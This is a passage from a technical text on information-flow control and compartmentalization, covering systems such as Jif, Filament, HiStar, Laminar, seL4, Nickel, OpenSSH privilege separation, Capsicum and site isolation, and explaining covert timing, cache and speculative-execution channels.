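Time is the weakest point of the argument. The basic model has no clock, so a public process cannot measure how long it waited for its turn. Krohn and Tromer sketched an extension that adds clock ticks, each an event called tock, and a call that waits for messages until a set number of ticks have passed. They expect the proof to hold for every scheduler if tock is a high event, which low (public) processes cannot see, but only for some schedulers if tock is low. A plug-in that keeps the processor busy when a bit of Bob's page is 1 can delay a public process under many ordinary schedulers, and a public process that can count ticks will detect the delay.

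## Choosing the layer of enforcement and verifying it

The layer that checks the labels partly determines how closely a real system meets the conditions of Krohn and Tromer's proof. Flume's monitor tracks only whole processes and relies on all of Linux. A designer could instead put the checks in the compiler, a purpose-built kernel, a language and a kernel together, or the processor. These choices differ in how finely they track data, how much code rewriting they require, how large the TCB is, and how much they slow programs down.

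### Labels in the programming language

Jif, an extension of Java, makes a label part of each variable's type, and its compiler refuses to build a program that breaks the flow rules. To catch implicit flows, a compiler of this kind also keeps a label for the current point in the program, known as the pc label (for "program counter"). The pc label gains the tags of a branch's condition when the branch starts and loses them when it ends. An assignment x := e is legal only if

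label(e) ∪ pc ⊆ label(x).

Because the pc label falls again after the branch, a program can finish using Bob's page and then write public text, which a Flume process without b− cannot do. LIO, a Haskell library, is between these two approaches. It attaches labels to blocks of computation and checks them while the program runs.

Jif needs its own compiler, which has discouraged many programmers from using it. *Filament* (Ching, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) brought the same kind of checking to Rust as an ordinary library. A secret integer with the label A has the type `Labeled<i32, A>`, while a plain `i32` is public. If a program adds a value labelled A to one labelled B, the compiler infers that the sum has the label AB. The labels exist only during compilation, so they add no run-time overhead.

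Suppose a program counts the days on which Alice and Bob are both free. Alice's calendar has the label A and Bob's has B. In simplified form, the program is:

```
let mut count = Labeled::<i32, A>::new(0);
pc_block! { (AB) {
    if alice_free && bob_free { count = count + 1; }
}}
```

The compiler rejects the assignment to `count` because the branch depends on both calendars. This makes the pc label AB, and data labelled AB may not flow to A. The explicit flow is legal, since `count + 1` and `count` both have the label A. The program compiles if the programmer declares `count` with the label AB. The programmer has to mark each branch on a secret with `pc_block!`, because Filament cannot yet infer the pc label where such a block begins.

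Ching and colleagues converted five programs to use Filament. Servo, a browser engine with 327,096 lines, needed 64 more. JPMail, an email program in which secrets reach most of the code, grew from 1,894 lines to 2,006. Build times rose by less than 10% in the four programs they timed. Cocoon, an earlier Rust library, confines all work on secrets to special blocks. On the same four programs, Filament needed two blocks, compared with 36 for Cocoon, and avoided 12 exceptions that Cocoon's stricter rules had required.

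Filament helps honest programmers avoid mistakes, but it cannot contain a hostile plug-in. When a program calls an ordinary library function on secret data, Filament passes the function the unlabeled values and labels the result. If the function posts the data to a website, the compiler will not detect the leak. Any code can also call `declassify`. Ching and colleagues therefore treat third-party libraries as trusted, along with the compiler. Filament's lattice is fixed at compile time, so a website could not create a new tag each time a user signs up.

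### A kernel built for labels: HiStar

A kernel can contain hostile programs in any language, because they all need it to reach anything outside their own memory. Zeldovich and colleagues built HiStar from six types of object:

- threads, which run code
- address spaces, which determine what memory a thread can reach
- segments, which hold bytes, much as a file does
- gates, which transfer control to other code in a protected way
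- containers, which hold other objects and ration resources
- devices, such as the network card

Every object in HiStar has a label, which is fixed at creation for everything except threads. An untrusted library outside the kernel builds nearly all of the Unix environment from these objects, so a bug in the library's file code cannot override a label. HiStar also has no superuser, so an administrator can set disk quotas without gaining any right to read users' files.

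HiStar calls a tag a category, and a label gives each tag a level.

| Level | Meaning for one tag |
|---|---|
| ★ | this thread or gate owns the tag and may ignore its restrictions |
| 0 | other threads cannot modify the object by default |
| 1 | no restriction (the usual level) |
| 2 | other threads may read the object but not export its contents |
| 3 | other threads cannot read the object by default |

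Levels 2 and 3 correspond to Flume's export protection and read protection. They differ because each thread has a clearance, normally 2, which limits how far it may raise its own label. If no tag's owner is involved, information may flow from label L₁ to label L₂ only if L₁(c) ≤ L₂(c) for every tag c. An owner's ★ counts as the highest level when the owner reads and as the lowest when the owner writes.

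Zeldovich and colleagues tested the design on ClamAV, a virus scanner with over 40,000 lines of code. The scanner has to open private files, and its updates arrive too quickly to audit. A separate update program needs the network. On Linux, a compromised scanner could send a user's files out directly, take over another process, or leave the data in the temporary directory for the update program to send. It could also signal to the update program by locking parts of the virus database.

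On HiStar, Bob creates two tags, br for reading and bw for writing, and gives his files the label {br 3, bw 0, 1}, where the final 1 is the level for all other tags. He then starts a 110-line program called `wrap`, which creates a third tag, v. `wrap` then starts the scanner with ownership of br and with v at level 3, and gives it a private temporary directory, also with v at level 3.

| Attempt | Deciding comparison | Result |
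|---|---|---|
| Scanner reads Bob's file | the scanner owns br | allowed |
| Scanner changes Bob's file | v: 3 ≤ 1 | blocked |
| Scanner writes to the network or the update program | v: 3 ≤ 1 | blocked |
| Update program reads Bob's file | br: 3 ≤ 1, and its clearance is only 2 | blocked |
| Scanner reports to `wrap` | `wrap` owns v | allowed |

The scanner owns br, so br alone would not stop it from releasing Bob's files. The tag v stops it, and also restricts every helper program the scanner starts. Bob has to trust `wrap` and the kernel, but not ClamAV.

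HiStar's TCB is small. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues describe HiStar as comparable in size to their own kernel, which has 8,830 lines of C. In a 2011 account of HiStar, Zeldovich and colleagues report a dynamic web server with only a few thousand lines of trusted code. But existing programs have to move off Linux and rely on whatever HiStar's Unix library supplies.

### Language and kernel together: Laminar

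A kernel can label memory only in pages, which suits files better than the objects inside a program, while a language can label those objects but not files. *Laminar* (2009) describes a system that uses one set of labels for both. A modified Java virtual machine (the program that runs Java code) checks objects in memory, and a Linux kernel module checks files, pipes and network connections.

Programmers put all code that touches labelled data inside security regions. Each region has a secrecy label, an integrity label and privileges, which a thread takes on when it enters and gives up when it leaves. The virtual machine checks every read and write of an object inside a region, while outside it only has to confirm that the objects have no labels.

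Laminar's regions also hide implicit flows. Suppose h is secret, l is public and false, and a region runs "if h then l := true". When h is true, the virtual machine blocks the assignment, runs the region's mandatory error handler, and continues after the region. When h is false, the region ends normally. Either way, l stays false and the program continues from the same place. A region that loops forever when h is true still leaks one bit, because Laminar does not handle leaks through termination or timing.

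The developers added labels to four existing programs.

| Program | Original lines | Lines added | Time in regions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradeSheet, student marks | 900 | 92 | 6% | 7% |
| Battleship, a game | 1,700 | 95 | 54% | 56% |
| Calendar | 6,200 | 290 | 1% | 14% |
| FreeCS, a chat server | 22,000 | 1,200 | under 1% | under 1% |

These tests left out the display, the network and most other input and output, so the slowdown in normal use should be smaller. Battleship's slowdown fell to 1% when the program displayed each move. Adding labels exposed a leak in GradeSheet's original policy, which let any student see the class average and so learn something about other students' marks.

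Laminar adds about 3,500 lines of code to a TCB that already includes Linux and the Java virtual machine. Its prototype also relies on programmers to follow the rules that keep secrets from escaping a region through a method's local variables. It doesn't check those rules, so hostile code could break them.

### Labels in the processor

Tagged hardware stores labels alongside data and checks them as instructions run, so it can track data inside a program without a special compiler. Examples include RIFLE (2004) and a tagged-memory design by Zeldovich and others (2008). CHERI also uses hardware tags, but they protect pointers rather than label secrets. Trusted software still has to define what the labels mean and manage them, and the approach needs processors that most people do not have.

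The table compares the software systems, with Flume included for reference.

| System | What it labels | Changes to applications | TCB | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filament | variables | 0.02% to 24% more lines | compiler, libraries and operating system | none |
| Flume | processes | about 1% of MoinMoin's lines | 21,500 lines plus Linux | 43% fewer page reads per second |
| HiStar | threads and other kernel objects | a 110-line launcher for ClamAV | a kernel about the size of seL4 | "acceptable", according to its developers |
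| Laminar | Java objects, threads and files | 5% to 10% more lines | 3,500 lines plus Linux and the Java virtual machine | under 1% to 56% |

The percentages come from different programs, so they show the kind of cost to expect and do not rank the systems.

### Proving that a kernel enforces the policy: seL4

A small TCB can still contain mistakes. The automatic bug-finding tools KLEE and STACK both found incorrect or missing checks in HiStar. In 2013, Murray and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the C code of seL4, a general-purpose microkernel. They believed it was the first such proof for any kernel of that type.

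seL4 has no labels. It controls access through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name a resource and grant rights over it. For this proof, start-up code divides the system into partitions, distributes the capabilities and then removes itself. The capabilities determine which partitions may affect which others, and that becomes the flow policy.

The property is called nonleakage, a form of intransitive noninterference. Let sources(n, s, p) be the set of partitions that the policy allows to influence partition p, directly or through others, during the next n steps from state s. Take any two states s and t that the system can reach, with the scheduler in the same condition in both. Nonleakage requires that

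if s and t look the same to every partition in sources(n, s, p), they still look the same to p after n steps.

Suppose Bob's page is in a partition that may not influence the stranger's. Replacing the page's text in state s gives a state t that the stranger cannot tell apart from s, now or later. Unlike purging, this test covers secrets that were stored from the start, but it allows information about how many steps each partition has taken to reach the others. That reveals no secrets here, because the schedule is fixed and need not be kept secret from any partition.

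Murray and colleagues proved the property for an abstract specification of the kernel and carried it over to the C code with an earlier proof that the code refines the specification. Refinement can introduce leaks, as with Flume's choice of process numbers, so they removed from the specification every open choice whose result a program could see. This work took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months and exposed places where the kernel made visible choices using data missing from the specification. Each of these was a possible channel.

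The kernel itself needed little change. The old scheduler let one partition's activity affect when another ran, so the team added one that gives each partition a fixed time slice in a fixed order. Apart from that, they made one minor change to simplify the proof. They dealt with the other channels by restricting how people may configure the system:

- **Interrupts:** Only the timer may interrupt the processor. Device drivers have to keep checking their devices for new data.
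- **Direct memory access:** Devices may not write to memory by themselves, because the proof does not model it.
- **Communication:** A one-way channel has to use shared memory or messages that never make the sender wait. The partitions cannot add or remove channels later.

The rule against removing channels came from a leak that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it, so the effect of a deletion depends on whether another partition still holds one. Two partitions can use this difference to signal. To prevent this, the start-up code keeps a spare copy of every such capability where no partition can reach it, so no partition can delete the last one.

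The proof assumes that the machine has a single processor and that the compiler, linker, hardware, boot code and 450 lines of assembly are correct. It does not cover timing channels through shared caches. A partition can also overrun its time slice by making a system call just before the slice ends, and the next partition may be able to measure the resulting delay.

These restrictions suit an aircraft or a military gateway better than a website. The number of partitions is fixed at start-up, while a wiki gains users all the time. One partition can hold a whole copy of Linux, so seL4 could isolate a wiki server from other services, but it would not separate Alice from Bob inside that server.

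### Finding channels automatically: Nickel

In *Nickel* (2018), Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues replaced most of the manual proof with an automatic solver and applied the method to a kernel with decentralised labels. A developer using Nickel writes the flow policy, a precise specification of each system call, and a description of which states look alike to each program. The developer also supplies an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. The Z3 solver then checks unwinding conditions like Rushby's for every system call and every state that satisfies the invariant.

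Suppose a system call on a memory page returns "no such page" if the page is free and "access denied" if another program is using it. Two states that differ only in whether a secret program has claimed page 7 look the same to a public program, but the call returns a different error in each. The secret program could therefore send one bit by claiming the page or leaving it free. The differing errors violate the condition that states that look alike must give the same output, so Nickel reports the system call and the two states as a counterexample.

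A counterexample may also mean that the invariant is too weak or that the description of which states look alike is wrong. The developer fixes whichever is wrong and runs the check again. Mistakes in these two inputs can make the check fail, but they cannot make a leaky design pass. Someone has to review the policy by hand, because a mistake there can let a leak through. Once the interface passes, Nickel checks that the C code produces the same outputs as the specification.

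Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues applied Nickel to three systems.

| System | Operations | Lines of policy | Solver time | One author's verification effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiStar, a kernel modelled on HiStar | 46 | 26 | 72 minutes | 6 weeks |
| NiKOS, a small kernel that isolates processes | 7 | 14 | 7 seconds | 2 weeks |
| ARINC 653, an aviation standard | 14 | 33 | 8 seconds | 1 week |

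For ARINC 653, Nickel checked only the specification and found the three channels that other researchers had already reported: missing permission checks, identifiers drawn from a shared supply, and error codes that reveal too much. In a further test, Nickel caught each of a series of well-known channels added one at a time to NiStar's specification.

NiStar's flow rule is the same as Flume's message rule, but NiStar's proof extends to the kernel's C code. NiStar also closes channels that remained in HiStar. In HiStar, a thread with permission to write to a container can delete an object inside it, even without permission to write to the object. Another thread that can read the object sees whether it still exists, and so receives one bit of information. NiStar requires the deleting thread to have permission to write to the object as well. The drawback is that an object nobody has permission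 to write to stays until a trusted clean-up program removes it.

NiStar treats processor time in the same way, as a set of labelled slices. One thread can give a slice to another only if the labels allow information to flow between them. In one experiment, a background process repeatedly started and stopped 30 others while a second process counted the time slices between its own turns. This count varied with the background activity under an ordinary round-robin scheduler but stayed constant under NiStar's.

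Nickel does not cover physical time and cannot handle multiple processors or designs that make random choices. NiStar therefore names each object by its container instead of using random tags like Flume's. The guarantee also depends on Z3, Nickel's own checking code and some unverified start-up code.

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues mention a 2016 proof of process isolation for the mCertiKOS kernel, covering both C and assembly, and a 2017 proof for Komodo, which isolates programs in protected areas of memory. Covern, a 2018 logic from Murray and others, addresses threads that share memory, which neither seL4's proof nor Nickel can handle. Tools for programmers have become easier to use but have not gained comparable proofs. For example, Filament, released in April 2026, has no proof of noninterference and assumes a single thread.

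### Which layer fits the wiki

If the wiki is MoinMoin, with its existing Python code and plug-ins from strangers, labeling whole processes is the practical choice. Jif, Filament and Laminar would require rewriting it in another language. HiStar and NiStar have a much smaller TCB, but someone would have to get Apache, Python and every plug-in working on their partial versions of Unix. That work might be worthwhile for medical records, but probably not for an ordinary wiki.

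The checks would run faster inside Linux than in a separate monitor like Flume's, though Bob would still have to trust Linux. *Laminar* reports that its kernel module added less than 8% to the time most system calls took in programs without labels, whereas Flume made system calls take 4 to 35 times as long. The module also works for programs not written in Java, as long as all threads in a process have the same label. MoinMoin already meets that condition on Flume, where each request gets its own process.

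Laminar's design is the better fit for a new wiki. A single long-running process could serve everyone by entering a region labelled {b} for Bob's request and one labelled {a} for Alice's, which avoids the delay of starting a process for every request. But a wiki would do most of its page formatting inside regions, so Battleship's 56% is a better guide to the slowdown than the chat server's 1%, although disk and network delays would hide some of it. Plug-ins from strangers should still run in separate labelled processes, at least until the virtual machine checks local variables.

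The release program holds b−, so process labels don't restrict what it does with Bob's data. It is a good candidate for Filament because it is small and its authors are trusted. It also handles only a few kinds of data, such as page text and login strings, so a fixed set of labels is enough. A reviewer could then start with the calls to `declassify` and the library functions that receive secrets, and let the compiler check the ordinary assignments between them.

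## Dividing a program into compartments

The Flume version of the wiki has two parts, a large one that formats pages and a small launcher that holds b−. Developers have divided many widely used programs, including web browsers and login servers, in a similar way but without labels. Each part is a compartment, with its own memory and limits on which files it may open and which other parts it may contact. An attacker who takes over one compartment gets access only to what that compartment could already reach.

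Isolation of this kind determines which compartments may communicate. Flow control also governs what the receiver may pass on. Suppose that compartment A stores Bob's page, B formats pages and C is connected to the network. A may send to B and B may send to C, but A may not send to C. With isolation alone, B can still deliver the page to C because both steps are allowed. In the table, the label column assumes that A has the secrecy label {b}, C has an empty label and none of the three holds b−.

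| Message | Isolation alone | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| A to C directly | blocked | blocked |
| A to B | allowed | allowed if B has added b |
| B to C, before B adds b | allowed | allowed |
| B to C, after B adds b | allowed | blocked |

Without labels, a designer could cut the link from B to C, but B could then never send anything to the network, even before it had read a secret. The designer could also check every chain of links as well as every direct link, as the seL4 proof does, but this is hard when compartments are created and removed as the system runs. The more common solution is to keep the secret out of any compartment that could pass it on.

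### Splitting the OpenSSH server

OpenSSH lets people log in to a remote machine. Its server needs superuser rights, which override almost every permission on the machine, for as long as a connection lasts, because it has to sign with the machine's private key and create terminals. It also reads network data from people who have not logged in yet, so a bug in that code could give a stranger control of the machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the server in two, a method they call privilege separation. The same steps suit most programs:

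1. List the assets and the untrusted inputs. Here the assets are the private key, the password database and the superuser rights. The untrusted input is everything that arrives from the network before login.
2. Draw a boundary between them. One process, the monitor, keeps the assets, and a child process handles the network traffic.
3. Give each part the least authority it needs. Before login, the child runs under an otherwise unused user ID and sees an empty directory in place of the file system.
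4. Define a narrow interface. The child may send the monitor only requests from a short table, and only at the right stage. At first it may ask for key-exchange parameters and for a signature, each once. After the key exchange it may ask whether a user name is valid, and only then may it submit a password.
5. Check every value that crosses. The monitor checks each request and shuts down if it receives one that the current stage does not permit.

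The child never receives the private key. It sends the monitor a request to sign a hash of the values exchanged with the client, and gets back only the signature. A hijacked child might obtain one signature it should not have, but it cannot obtain the key. The design depends on withholding the key because the child has a network connection, and Provos and colleagues could not stop a hijacked child from opening other connections.

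After login, the child needs the user's rights, but Unix does not let an unprivileged process change its identity. The child therefore exports its state to the monitor, including the session's encryption keys and compression state, and exits. The monitor starts a new process under the user's identity, which continues from the same point. The new process unpacks the exported state itself, so corrupt data in it cannot affect the monitor.

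Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH by altering only about 950 of its 44,000 lines and adding about 3,000. An uncompressed login slowed slightly, from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds. Counting outside libraries, 68% of the code now runs without special privilege. Assuming that bugs are spread evenly through the code, they estimate that two thirds of future bugs will not give an attacker extra rights. Their stronger evidence is five real vulnerabilities that the split would have contained, including some that nobody knew about when they built it. One was in a third-party compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it.

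### Newer mechanisms and their costs

In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues added finer control to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. A process that calls `cap_enter` permanently loses access to anything with a global name, such as a file path or another process's number. It can use only the file descriptors that it already holds or that another process gives it. A program can wrap each descriptor as a capability and choose which of about 60 rights it carries, so that a sandbox can, for example, read a file but not change its permissions. A capability for a directory covers everything beneath it, but Capsicum refuses any path that contains "..", because two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise rearrange directories during a lookup and reach files outside the one they were given.

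A simple operation on a wrapped descriptor takes about 0.06 microseconds longer. Starting a sandbox added 2.4 milliseconds to each run of the compression program gzip, whatever the file size. Watson and colleagues also compared the code that Google's Chromium browser needed for sandboxing on different systems.

| System and mechanism | Lines of code | What the sandbox left open |
|---|---|---|
| Windows access control lists | 22,350 | network connections and some USB sticks |
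| Linux `seccomp`, which filters system calls | 11,301 | reading any file |
| Linux `chroot`, which hides the file system | 605 | the network and shared memory |
| Mac OS X Seatbelt | 560 | some shared memory |
| Linux SELinux | 200 | system settings files, and interference between sandboxes |
| FreeBSD Capsicum | 100 | whatever the browser hands to the sandbox |

Capsicum's designers made this comparison in 2010, so it favours their system and describes old versions of the others. The 100 lines were enough only because Google had already divided Chromium into processes. Like OpenSSH's monitor, Capsicum does not track data, so a sandbox that holds a readable descriptor for Bob's page and a writable one for a network connection can copy the page to the connection.

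CHERI implements capabilities in the processor. Each pointer carries the bounds of the memory it can reach and the access it permits, and the hardware prevents a program from forging one. Compartments can therefore share an address space and exchange a few bytes without copying them. The larger pointers take up more of the processor's cache, and some C programs need changes. Availability is the main obstacle. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) described CHERI as still a research prototype. Some companies have since worked on CHERI chips for small embedded devices, but someone running a wiki on an ordinary server cannot rely on having one.

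Software can provide similar isolation on existing processors. Firefox uses the RLBox framework to isolate libraries that decode images, sound and video. These libraries often have bugs, and they handle files from untrusted sources. One version of RLBox puts the library in a separate process. Another uses software fault isolation, in which the compiler adds checks that stop the library from accessing memory outside its own area. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* (2020) reports that pages took 13% longer to load with separate processes and 3% longer with software fault isolation. The production version compiles the library to WebAssembly, a portable code format that gives each module its own block of memory.

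Browsers also have to isolate websites from one another. Chrome once loaded pages from several sites into the same process, where a page that exploited a browser bug could read another site's data. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google gave each site its own processes. A trusted browser process controls which cookies, passwords and data files each site's processes may receive. The work took almost 450,000 lines of code. It became urgent partly because researchers discovered processor side channels that let a page read memory elsewhere in its own process.

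At the median, users had 6.2 page processes open instead of 4.4. Memory use rose by 9% to 13%, less than the number of processes did, because each process was smaller. The time until a page first showed content rose by at most 2.25% overall. It rose more for pages reached with the back or forward button, from 177 to 227 milliseconds at the 25th percentile.

Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site read another's documents. The new design largely blocks this kind of attack. Reports of such bugs fell from nine in the six months before the launch to two in the six months after. These numbers are small, but the design should produce such a drop. Phones have less memory, so Chrome for Android at first isolated only sites where users enter passwords, according to the Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019).

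Site isolation still has the A, B, C problem. A page may include a script from another company, and that script runs in the page's process with access to the page's data. Process boundaries don't stop the script from sending that data to its author.

A small virtual machine gives a compartment its own operating-system kernel. An attacker who hijacks the compartment then has to defeat the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware among virtual machines, instead of a kernel shared with other compartments. Virtines, a research system, runs just one function in each virtual machine. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of compartmentalization by Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, notes that crossing such a boundary means switching the tables that map memory and saving the processor's registers. Virtual machines therefore suit a plug-in that formats a whole page at a time better than a library that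 the program calls thousands of times a second.

### The confused deputy and other interface flaws

Even when a boundary holds, an attacker can trick a program on one side of it into misusing authority that the attacker lacks. A program tricked this way is called a confused deputy. In Norm Hardy's original example from 1988, a compiler had permission to update a billing file. A user named that file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

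Capabilities prevent this case. If the user has to hand over an open file instead of a name, the compiler writes with the user's rights, which don't cover the billing file. Capabilities help Bob less. The malicious plug-in that got his release program to publish his diary was already allowed to read the diary and lacked only the right to publish it, so it could have handed over a valid read capability. To stop that attack, the release program has to reject instructions from untrusted sources, as robust declassification requires.

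The problem can appear when a developer isolates existing code, as in the image-processing program ImageMagick. A tool called Cali can put Ghostscript, a library with a history of serious bugs, in its own process. Ghostscript reports messages by calling an ImageMagick function with a destination address, some text and a length. ImageMagick copies the text to that address without checking any of these values. This was harmless while both were parts of one trusted program, but after the split it lets a hijacked Ghostscript write any data anywhere in ImageMagick's memory.

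Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues found this flaw with ConfFuzz, a tool that corrupts data crossing a possible boundary in either direction and looks for failures on the other side. They tried 39 ways of dividing 25 popular applications and found 629 potential vulnerabilities, which fall into three groups.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | a shared structure contains leftover bytes of a secret | tools that detect uninitialised memory |
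| Corrupted data | the other side supplies a false length or address | bounds checks, as in CHERI |
| Wrong order or timing | the other side changes a value after the check but before its use | copying the value to private memory first |

The 629 flaws come from programs that were not written to withstand a malicious component, so the total reflects what happens when someone adds isolation without further hardening. Some interfaces had no flaws. The number of functions in an interface did not predict how many flaws it had. The complexity of the objects passed across it mattered more, and a handful of objects often accounted for most of an interface's flaws. Simple interfaces were not always safe, and the study includes a working attack that extracts isolated keys from the OpenSSL cryptography library. Many repairs require redesigning the interface, because no local check can tell whether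 a complicated object is valid.

RLBox makes some of these mistakes harder to make. The compiler prevents Firefox's code from using a value from an isolated library until the value has passed a check. In information-flow terms, the value starts with no integrity tag and the check endorses it. Lefeuvre and colleagues also treat interface safety as a form of information-flow control in their survey. But programmers still write many of the checks, and RLBox cannot verify that those checks are correct.

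### Why so few programs are divided

Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues surveyed 211 research works and 61 deployed programs. More than 40 of the deployed programs belong to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers specialise in security. They also searched 1,520 popular packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, for signs of compartments and found them in at most 56, or under 4%. The search used keywords in the source code, so it may have missed some.

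The survey's main explanation is that dividing a program safely takes rare skills. The developer has to decide which parts need which rights, foresee misuse of every interface, and keep the division correct as the program changes. In nearly all of the 61 programs, the developers found the boundaries by hand and settled for two or three compartments. A compartment that is too strict breaks features, as has happened to OpenSSH users.

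Research tools could help, but they often don't solve the problems that deployed programs have. All the automatic tools in the survey separate pieces of code, such as one library from another, while a web server more often needs to separate customers who are all served by the same code. Deployed programs also usually need to keep working after one compartment crashes, and few research designs attempt this.

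Separation can also make software too slow. Microsoft isolated the graphics system in early versions of Windows NT but moved it back into the kernel in version 4.0 for this reason. Faster hardware has since made the slowdown easier to accept. The habit of using `fork` is harder to change. Most of the deployed programs rely on this Unix call, which starts a child process with a copy of the parent's memory. To move to a lighter mechanism, programmers must find every piece of data that the child inherited automatically and pass it explicitly.

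### Why labels spread even less

The survey's 61 deployed programs include no DIFC operating system, and Flume, HiStar and Asbestos remained research projects. There is evidence about several possible reasons for this, but none of it is conclusive.

The platform a program needs seems to explain adoption better than the amount of rewriting does. Moving MoinMoin to Flume meant changing about 1% of its lines, while OpenSSH's developers changed about 2% to add privilege separation. Privilege separation works on almost any Unix system, so they could release it without asking anyone else. A program written for Flume or HiStar runs only where someone has installed that system. Google's site isolation was a far larger project than Flume, but Google controlled the whole browser and could deliver the change to its users.

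Flume's slowness may also have discouraged people, since it slowed the wiki far more than isolating libraries slowed Firefox. But Laminar, another label system, barely slowed a chat server, so the slowness of Flume's prototype cannot explain why other label systems failed to spread.

Labels are also easy to get wrong, as in the Apache example, and the mistakes are hard to diagnose. But compartments are difficult to use too, and Watson and colleagues consider programming effort the largest single problem for Capsicum and other forms of privilege separation. This difficulty helps to explain why both approaches are uncommon, but it does less to explain why labels are rarer than compartments.

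Another explanation is that many developers do not need to control what happens to data after a program reads it. Most of the deployed designs in the survey are sandboxes, which protect the rest of a system from code that an attacker might take over. An image decoder needs only the image, so isolation is enough. In Bob's wiki, however, an untrusted plug-in has to read the secret to do its job. Programs like this need labels most, and the people whose data is at risk are often not the ones who choose the software.

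Ordinary operating systems still use labels in a reduced form. Lecture notes from the University of Washington list SELinux and Windows Mandatory Integrity Control as deployed systems with centrally controlled policies. SELinux labels processes and files, and an administrator's rules state which kinds of process may use which kinds of file. A process does not normally gain a tag by reading a file, so the rules restrict individual operations but do not track data from one operation to the next. Detailed rules are also difficult to maintain. In 2010, the standard Chromium policy for Fedora Linux put every sandbox in the same category, which risked letting sandboxes interfere with each other, and it let them read every file in the main settings directory.

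Windows gives each process and object an integrity level. By default, a process cannot modify an object above its own level, which helps stop a hijacked browser process from altering the user's files. Windows thus applies Biba's write rule but not the matching read rule, so a process at a higher level can open a file that the browser downloaded and keep its level. Anything the file then causes that process to do is done with the higher level's authority.

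## Finding leaks outside the model: timing and shared hardware

A proof of noninterference covers only the channels in its model. Krohn and Tromer's model of Flume has no caches, and the 2013 proof about seL4 accounts for the number of execution steps but not for elapsed time. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) note in *Time Protection* that the seL4 proof rules out leaks through any machine state that the kernel accesses, but not through state hidden from it. Processors contain a lot of such state because their makers add hidden memory to speed up programs. Anyone who wants to contain the wiki's plug-ins therefore has to keep looking for channels after finishing the proof.

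### An order for the search

It makes sense to start with channels in the system's own interface, since a designer can find them by reading the specification and close them in software. Hardware channels are harder to find and close because they depend on details that manufacturers often don't publish. Outside services come last because each may have its own versions of all these channels.

| Where to look | How a plug-in could send a bit | Usual defence |
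|---|---|---|
| Shared names and counters | use up numbers, so that a public process sees a gap | a separate supply for each label |
| Shared storage and quotas | take the last free page of memory, or leave it | a fixed quota for each label |
| Scheduling | keep the processor busy, or leave it idle | fixed time slices |
| Caches | change which data the processor can reach quickly | dividing or clearing the caches |
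| Speculative execution | make trusted code leave traces of a secret in a cache | separate processes and the cache defences |
| Services used by both sides | change the service's load, records or bill | a separate copy for each label |

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues give an example of a storage channel. On a machine with N free pages of memory, a secret process takes N − 1 of them, then sends a bit by either taking the last one or leaving it. A public process asks for a page and learns the bit from whether the request succeeds. Fixed quotas prevent this but leave some memory idle. Quotas don't help if the system publishes how much memory each process uses, because a secret process can then send the number x by allocating x pages. The system also has to hide that figure from public processes.

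Murray and colleagues suggest refusing system calls once too little of the time slice remains for the longest possible call to finish. A scheduling channel can work even if the receiver has no clock on the same machine, because a public process can keep contacting a remote server, which measures the gaps between messages.

Suppose the wiki and a public process both query one database, which keeps recent results in memory. The public process may get a faster answer if the wiki has just asked for the same record. The operator can follow Lampson's transitivity rule by running a separate copy of the database for each label. Otherwise the shared database becomes part of the TCB, and someone has to search it for the same kinds of channel.

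### How a cache reveals another program's activity

Main memory is much slower than the processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. A program computes the same results with or without a cache, but it runs faster when its data is in the cache.

Programs that share a cache push each other's data out of it. Suppose a plug-in that has read Bob's page takes turns on the processor with a public process. To send a 1, the plug-in uses a lot of its own memory during its turn, and to send a 0 it uses very little. After a 1, the public process's data is no longer in the cache, so its next few reads are slow. The labels can't prevent this, because neither process has accessed anything that belongs to the other. The processor's records of recent branches and memory addresses can carry information in the same way.

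The plug-in in this example is designed to leak, but a program can also leak by accident, through what is called a side channel. Ge and colleagues reproduced an attack on the encryption program GnuPG in which a program on another core detected a pattern of activity in the shared cache that encoded the private key. Programmers can protect their own code with constant-time programming, which means that no memory address or branch depends on a secret. This doesn't help against a malicious plug-in, because its author wants it to leak, so the operating system or the hardware has to close the channel.

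### What Spectre changed

When a program reaches a branch, the processor often guesses which path the program will take and starts running it early, which is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but does not undo the changes to its caches. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in 2018, exploits those changes. For example, even if a program correctly checks that a position lies inside an array before reading it, the processor can read past the end of the array before the check takes effect and leave a trace of what it read in the cache. Buckley, Sison and colleagues describe this in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) as building a Trojan, a program that secretly works for an attacker, out of innocent code.

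Isolation inside one process, including software fault isolation and Laminar's security regions, often depends on checks of this kind. The checks still stop ordinary reads, but since 2018 designers have been unable to assume that they stop one part of a process from learning another part's data. This risk helped make Google's site isolation urgent. It is also a reason for a new wiki to run strangers' plug-ins in their own processes and to avoid keeping Alice's and Bob's pages in one long-running process.

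*Granite* (2026) reports that new attacks of this general kind keep appearing despite years of countermeasures. It gives a method for proving that a processor obeys a leakage contract, which lists the events that may affect timing. *SCHERI* (2026) proves that, on a processor design based on CHERI, speculation does not make a program leak secrets if the program leaks none under a contract of this kind. The proof is valuable for constant-time encryption code, but a hostile plug-in doesn't meet the condition, so the proof doesn't limit what the plug-in can leak.

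### Time protection in seL4

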